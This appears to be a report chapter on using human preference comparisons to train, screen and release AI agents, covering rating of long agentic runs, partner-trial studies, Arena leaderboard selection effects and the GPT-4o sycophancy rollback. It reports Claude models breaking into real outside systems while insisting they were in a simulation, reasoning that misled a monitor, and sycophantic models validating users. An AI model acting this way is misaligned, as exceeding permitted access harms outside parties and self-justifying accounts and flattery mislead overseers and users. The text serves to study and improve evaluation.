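People can't review long agentic runs the way they review short answers, which limits the obvious response of comparing agentic runs as well as chats. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

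Suppose an agent carries out a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and a rater can review the run in a tenth of that time. Comparing two runs would then take 5.4 hours. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Collecting that many would take 10,800 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person.

Measured times support the contrast between judging chats and judging agent runs. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), raters averaged about 57 seconds of active time per chat judgement. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, needed roughly 800 hours of human work, enough time for about 50,000 chat judgements at that rate. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers discussed any run on which the three disagreed.

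#### Rating the outcome

People usually agree about whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students read the full record of each run and marked a list of requirements as passed or failed. Two students agreed in 89–99% of cases, depending on the agent, on whether the run had fully succeeded. For the agent with 97.7% agreement, chance alone would have produced about 81%, because nearly all runs had the same result. Agreement was still high after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88.

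AI judges can do some of this work. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use phones, reports that an AI judge of whole runs agreed with people 89% of the time (kappa 0.77). A judge that assessed each step separately agreed with them less well (0.51–0.61), mainly because it was too lenient.

Outcome ratings capture little about how the agent reached the outcome. For example, an invoice gets paid whether the manager approves it or the agent uses her account to approve it. Developers can catch some of this behaviour with automatic checks for forbidden actions, like those of Gupta and colleagues, which wrongly flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs. But these checks only cover actions that someone thought to forbid in advance.

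#### Rating the steps

Judging individual steps would give the reward model more to learn from, if raters could do it reliably. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had computer science students find the step that caused each of more than 1,000 failures. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Agreement of 40% is far better than chance when a run has many steps, but a reward model trained on such labels would often penalise the wrong step.

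One reason the comparisons miss some behaviour is that a bad decision can look sensible until much later. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points in programming and research tasks where an agent could have gone in two directions and the record showed which worked better. In one case, an agent was reorganising the tests for a security program. In one attempt, the agent left an old check unchanged because the tests it had run so far passed, then failed the final tests. In another, it looked for checks that the reorganisation had made obsolete, and succeeded.

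The researchers asked 14 AI models to choose a direction without seeing what happened next. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after further work. More reasoning made no clear difference in the two models on which it was tested. An AI judge that scores steps as they happen will therefore be least reliable on decisions whose consequences take longest to appear.

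The judgement is much easier with hindsight. When two human reviewers saw summaries of what happened next, 170 of their 172 clear choices matched the recorded answer, and they had no clear preference in another 28 cases. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the same outcomes had determined the recorded answers.

#### Rating a summary

Summaries save the most time, but their value depends on who writes them and whether raters can check them. *LongRCA Bench* gave its students AI-written summaries to help them navigate each run. The summaries described what happened without suggesting a cause, and the students had to support their labels with evidence from the original record.

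Relying on an agent's own account of its behaviour is riskier. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, in runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

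Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the model's interpretation of the evidence was biased to justify continuing. An automatic monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident too, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as not real. A rater with only the model's summary would probably have done no better. Summaries for raters should therefore come from the record of actions, with each claim linked to the step that supports it.

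### Widening what the comparisons cover

Developers can start by making the situations in the comparisons more like those the agent will meet in use, with tools, detailed instructions and long tasks. Even superficial variety may help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to chat-based safety training, without changing the users' requests. None of the requests needed the tools, but misconduct in agentic tests fell slightly faster with these additions. Developers can also look for situations that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic imagines uses in which a failure would be harmful, then runs its models in simulations of them.

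Comparing two agentic runs is easier if both start from the same point. The developer can copy a run just before an important decision, let the agent continue with each option, and show raters the decision together with both results. Raters then don't have to read everything that came before.

One continuation in each direction isn't enough, because luck also affects the result. Suppose the better direction succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 50%. When exactly one of the two succeeds, it is the worse one 30% of the time ($0.15/0.50$). With ten continuations in each direction, the one with more successes is the better one roughly 86% of the time, ignoring ties. Pan and colleagues instead keep only cases where the result clearly follows from the decision. Training on these hindsight judgements can improve decisions made before the outcome is known. After training on such cases, a small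 model chose correctly in 187 of 390 cases from tasks it hadn't seen, up from 117.

The developer should also leave whole kinds of task out of training and use them for testing. For an agent that handles invoices, email, travel bookings and code, the developer could collect comparisons for the first three and test on code. If misconduct falls from 20% to 2% on the trained kinds but only to 15% on code, the agent has mostly learned how to behave in those three settings. Testing on new invoice prompts wouldn't reveal this. The developer also needs to leave at least one kind of task untested until the end, because repeatedly adjusting the training to improve the result on code effectively trains the agent on code.

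Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to a blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but the training made the test less informative about how the model would behave elsewhere. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods.

Tests on held-out tasks cover only the kinds of task that somebody thought to include. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misconduct as serious as the break-ins. The company had never included a security exercise in its tests that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added one and says other gaps probably remain.

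## Screening whole agents and deciding on release

At the end of training, a developer usually has several versions of an agent and must decide which to release, or whether to keep the agent already in use. People's preferences can inform this choice in several ways. In a side-by-side test, people see two versions' answers to the same request, without knowing which version wrote which, and pick the answer they prefer. In a partner trial, people play or work with each version and then say which they would rather play or work with again. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small random group of ordinary users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

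These methods can give different results. A side-by-side test usually compares single answers, so it can miss habits that please users at first but irritate them after a week. An A/B test can pick up such habits, but users normally see only one version, so the developer has to infer their preferences from thumbs-up clicks or how often they come back. Partner trials are slow, but researchers have learned the most from them about why people prefer one agent to another.

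### What people like in a partner

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* reports three experiments, with 501 people in total, using a game called Coins. Two players of different colours walk around a small room and collect coins. Every coin earns its collector 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. The researchers trained two selfish agents, which maximised only their own points, and two prosocial ones, which also gave weight to their partner's points. They then made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half its moves with random ones.

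In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, earning ten cents a point. They rated the agent's warmth and competence after each game, and after every two games they said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured both prosocial agents over both selfish ones. Each extra unit of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of being preferred by 2.23, enough to turn an even split into 69 to 31, while each extra unit of perceived competence multiplied the odds by 0.78, enough to turn it into 44 to 56.

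People also preferred partners with whom they had scored more, with an odds ratio of 1.12 per point in the game. This can't be compared directly with 2.23, which is per unit on a rating scale. Overall, the two ratings together predicted preferences better than the score did, reaching 0.44 against 0.36 on a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Some people may have rated an agent as warm because they already liked it. But the researchers decided which agents were prosocial, so at least part of the preference came from how the agents behaved.

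The researchers hadn't expected competence to count against an agent, and they leave the reason open. One possible reason is that, under the game's rules, a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of its partner's coins than a skilful one, and people did prefer the clumsy one. Some comments suggest that people may also have liked agents they could take advantage of. One participant wrote that an agent "wasn't very smart" and admitted stealing its coins because it was easy. A preference test may therefore favour agents that are easy to exploit.

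The second experiment changed the points so that nobody could lose any, and found the same pattern. The third tested what people did instead of what they said. Each of 301 people played once with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Perceived warmth again raised the odds of choosing the agent, by a factor of 2.10, while perceived competence made no significant difference. This choice resembles users' decision to keep or abandon a product. Since it agreed with the stated preferences about warmth, asking people what they prefer seems to be a reasonable and cheaper substitute for observing their choices.

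### When liking and scoring come apart

Players in Coins can gain at each other's expense, but players in the card game Hanabi share a score. They earn up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Because the score is shared, people might like whichever partner helps them score most.

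Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested whether a team's score predicts how people rate an AI agent's teamwork. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. The correlation between score and rating was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that moved at random, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings of the remaining agents. Two learned agents that scored best with unfamiliar AI partners got low ratings from people, while other learned agents, trained to rely less on private conventions, got some of the highest.

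Obvious mistakes seem to strongly affect how people rate an agent. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's teamwork rating drops by 9 points out of 35 when there is a one-percentage-point increase in how often it discards a card that its information shows is playable. This estimate goes beyond the data, because no agent except the random one made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time. A button that let people mark questionable moves gives more direct evidence. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent's information had already shown that the card couldn't be played.

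Siu and colleagues were following up a 2021 experiment in which 29 people played with a rule-based agent and a learned one. Scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and trusted it more. One player scored 57 points over three games with the learned agent and 28 with the rule-based one, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for the rule-based agent. Experienced players were much harsher on the learned agent than novices were. In the larger study, the same two kinds of agent received comparable teamwork ratings. The result of a partner trial may depend on the testers' experience, so developers should recruit people like those who will use the agent.

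Screening agents on scores alone could select a partner that people would soon abandon, so a developer can also use human preferences. To avoid selecting an agent that is pleasant but weak, the developer can first require a minimum level of task performance, then use preferences to choose among the agents that reach it. The voting site Arena now also counts how often an agent's command-line instructions fail, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

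Warmth ratings also measure only how an agent seems to people. The agents in Coins that seemed warm did cooperate, because the researchers had trained them to. But a chatbot can learn a warm manner without becoming more considerate of the user's interests.

### How many comparisons a decision needs

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons favours the new agent, the 95% margin of error is about

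$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near an even split, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires $n=0.25\times(1.96/0.02)^2\approx2{,}400$ comparisons. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The last column of the table shows how often a test would detect a small but real improvement.

| Comparisons | Margin of error (percentage points) | Chance of detecting a true win rate of 52% |
|---|---|---|
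| 100 | ±9.8 | 6% |
| 600 | ±4.0 | 16% |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 | 50% |
| 9,600 | ±1.0 | 97% |

A test with 2,400 comparisons will fail to distinguish a true win rate of 52% from 50% half the time. The developer needs about 4,900 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures hold only if the comparisons are independent. If each person supplies ten, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the survey formula for grouped raters multiplies the required number by $1+9\times0.1=1.9$. A margin of error of 2 points then takes about 4,600 comparisons instead of 2,400.

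An A/B test needs more data because most users never rate an answer. Suppose 4.0% of the current agent's answers get a thumbs-up, compared with 4.4% of the new agent's. The developer would need roughly 39,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer of a popular chatbot can collect that many quickly and so measure approval precisely, but this is of little use if approval is the wrong thing to measure.

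#### Rare failures

Win rates are almost useless for detecting rare failures. Even if a test of 2,400 answers includes a dangerous one that loses its comparison, the win rate falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

The developer therefore has to test for dangerous failures directly, and an agent that passes every trial can still fail dangerously. If an agent fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate just under that limit, an agent handling a million requests a day would fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

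The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. OpenAI warns in a clarification to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Luck inflates the top score among many finished versions, as it does among training checkpoints. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

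*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, said that companies use such tests to help decide what to release. Arena publishes scores only for models that are available to the public, so a company can test many variants and release the one that scored best.

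Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names to show how much luck can matter. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but those margins are why picking the higher score inflates the result. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of as much as 100 points from private testing, and Arena replied that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

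A rough calculation supports a figure of about that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 51.6% of votes. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model past several close rivals.

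#### Fresh votes

Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Under its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, but it marks the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until they have enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every score and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time.

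If Arena pools new votes with the old ones, the inflation shrinks as votes accumulate. About half of it remains after 3,000 votes from the selection stage and 3,000 new ones. A developer can remove all of it by retesting the chosen version and ignoring the earlier result.

But fresh votes from the same kind of voter can't show whether a company has tailored a model to those voters' tastes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to human preferences. Willison also complains that Arena's first response to Singh and colleagues ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the best score.

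Testing several variants is still worthwhile, because they usually do differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the measurement error one of $s$, and both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that will hold up in a new test is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

With $\tau=s=10$, the best of 27 variants would appear to be about 28 points above average, but it would score only about 14 points above average on a new test.

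Related variants may inflate the result less than unrelated ones because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on benchmark questions, not human votes. In 391 of 394 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even before correcting for private testing, so ranking one place higher is not a good reason to choose one agent over another.

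### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a release decision can go wrong when preference results look good. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each ChatGPT update went through. Automatic tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and experts tried the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users received the update in an A/B test. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

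The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment didn't come from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the clicks caused.

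The new model generally did well on the automatic tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. They were also more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. But some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The investigation reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

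OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and it chose to release. The events that followed took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- On Monday, OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

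OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

#### Why the A/B test did not help

OpenAI's A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also helped train the update. A filter has the same weakness when it uses the reward model that trained the agent. Adding users to the A/B test would have made the measure of approval more precise, but it would not have shown what users were approving of.

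How often users came back wasn't a good check either, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

The testers noticed something that did not show up in the numbers, but OpenAI had no rule allowing their concerns to stop a release. It has since promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small updates. In its first statement, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

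There is some public evidence of these changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) includes new tests for emotional reliance. The company's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety results for a routine 2026 ChatGPT update alongside those of earlier updates. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

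### Preference results and system cards

A later release by another company shows that users can prefer a new model that does worse on tests of honesty. For two weeks in November 2025, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons on their real requests. Users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time, according to the company's announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025). The lead is large, but the announcement gives no sample size, and the two decimal places would be meaningful only with tens of millions of comparisons.

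xAI reports the safety results in a separate document, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4.1 comes in one version that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a wrong answer that the user suggests | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie | 43% | 49% | 46% |

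The previous model in the preference test may not have been the same version of Grok 4, and nothing shows that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic. But readers of the announcement alone would not have learned that the rate of sycophancy had more than doubled. xAI writes in the card that it trained the model to be less sycophantic and that this worked. The rate may be lower than it would have been without that training, but it was still higher than Grok 4's.

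System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and risks, now cover such behaviour separately from popularity. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has sections on honesty and sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pre-release tests that cover the risk of misaligned behaviour. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI says its results come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise, so live A/B tests aren't the usual source of its safety evidence.

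Developers can also use preference data to choose between models after release. GPT-5 launched with a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continually trains this router on several signals, including how often users prefer each response and measured correctness. Without the correctness signal, user preferences might steer the router towards whichever model sounds better.

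### An ordered release check

Developers who already know that users love a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad safety result, so they should run the tests that can block a release before they ask which version people prefer.

1. Write down which tests can block the release and what result counts as a failure, before seeing any results. If the agent receives more training later, start again.
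2. Run the blocking tests. These should cover dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, harmful actions with tools, honesty and sycophancy, and include at least one kind of task that the developer kept out of training. If a version fails any of them, no win rate can make up for it.
3. Reject versions that fall below a minimum level of task performance. Use automatic checks or experts to measure this, because ordinary raters may approve a wrong answer.
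4. Let experienced testers use the remaining versions freely. If they have a concern, hold the release until someone has investigated it, even if the testers can't yet put a number on the problem.
5. Ask people which remaining version they prefer, in blind side-by-side tests or partner trials. The participants should resemble the intended users and shouldn't have supplied the training data. Their preferences can decide matters of tone, length and layout, and which acceptable partner is the most pleasant to work with. Look at the results for each large group of users as well as the average.
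6. Compare the winner with the current agent again, on new prompts, and rely only on this second result.
7. Run a small A/B test that includes at least one measure the agent wasn't trained on, such as experts' grades for the accuracy of randomly sampled answers. Treat an unexpectedly large rise in approval as a reason to repeat the sycophancy tests.
8. Release the agent in stages, keep the old version ready, and decide beforehand who can order a rollback.

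Suppose a developer has three candidate agents and will only consider releasing those that give sycophantic answers on at most 10% of test questions and complete at least 80% of their tasks.

| Version | Preferred to the current agent | Sycophantic answers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 12% | 86% |
| B | 55% | 6% | 85% |
| C | 57% | 7% | 74% |

Version A is the most popular but exceeds the sycophancy limit, and C completes too few tasks, so only B passes. If the developer had instead scored each version by adding the first and last columns and subtracting the middle one, A would have beaten B by 135 to 134. If B wins 53% of 2,400 new comparisons, with a margin of error of 2 points, it is probably a real improvement and can go to the A/B test. If B fails that test, the developer keeps the current agent.
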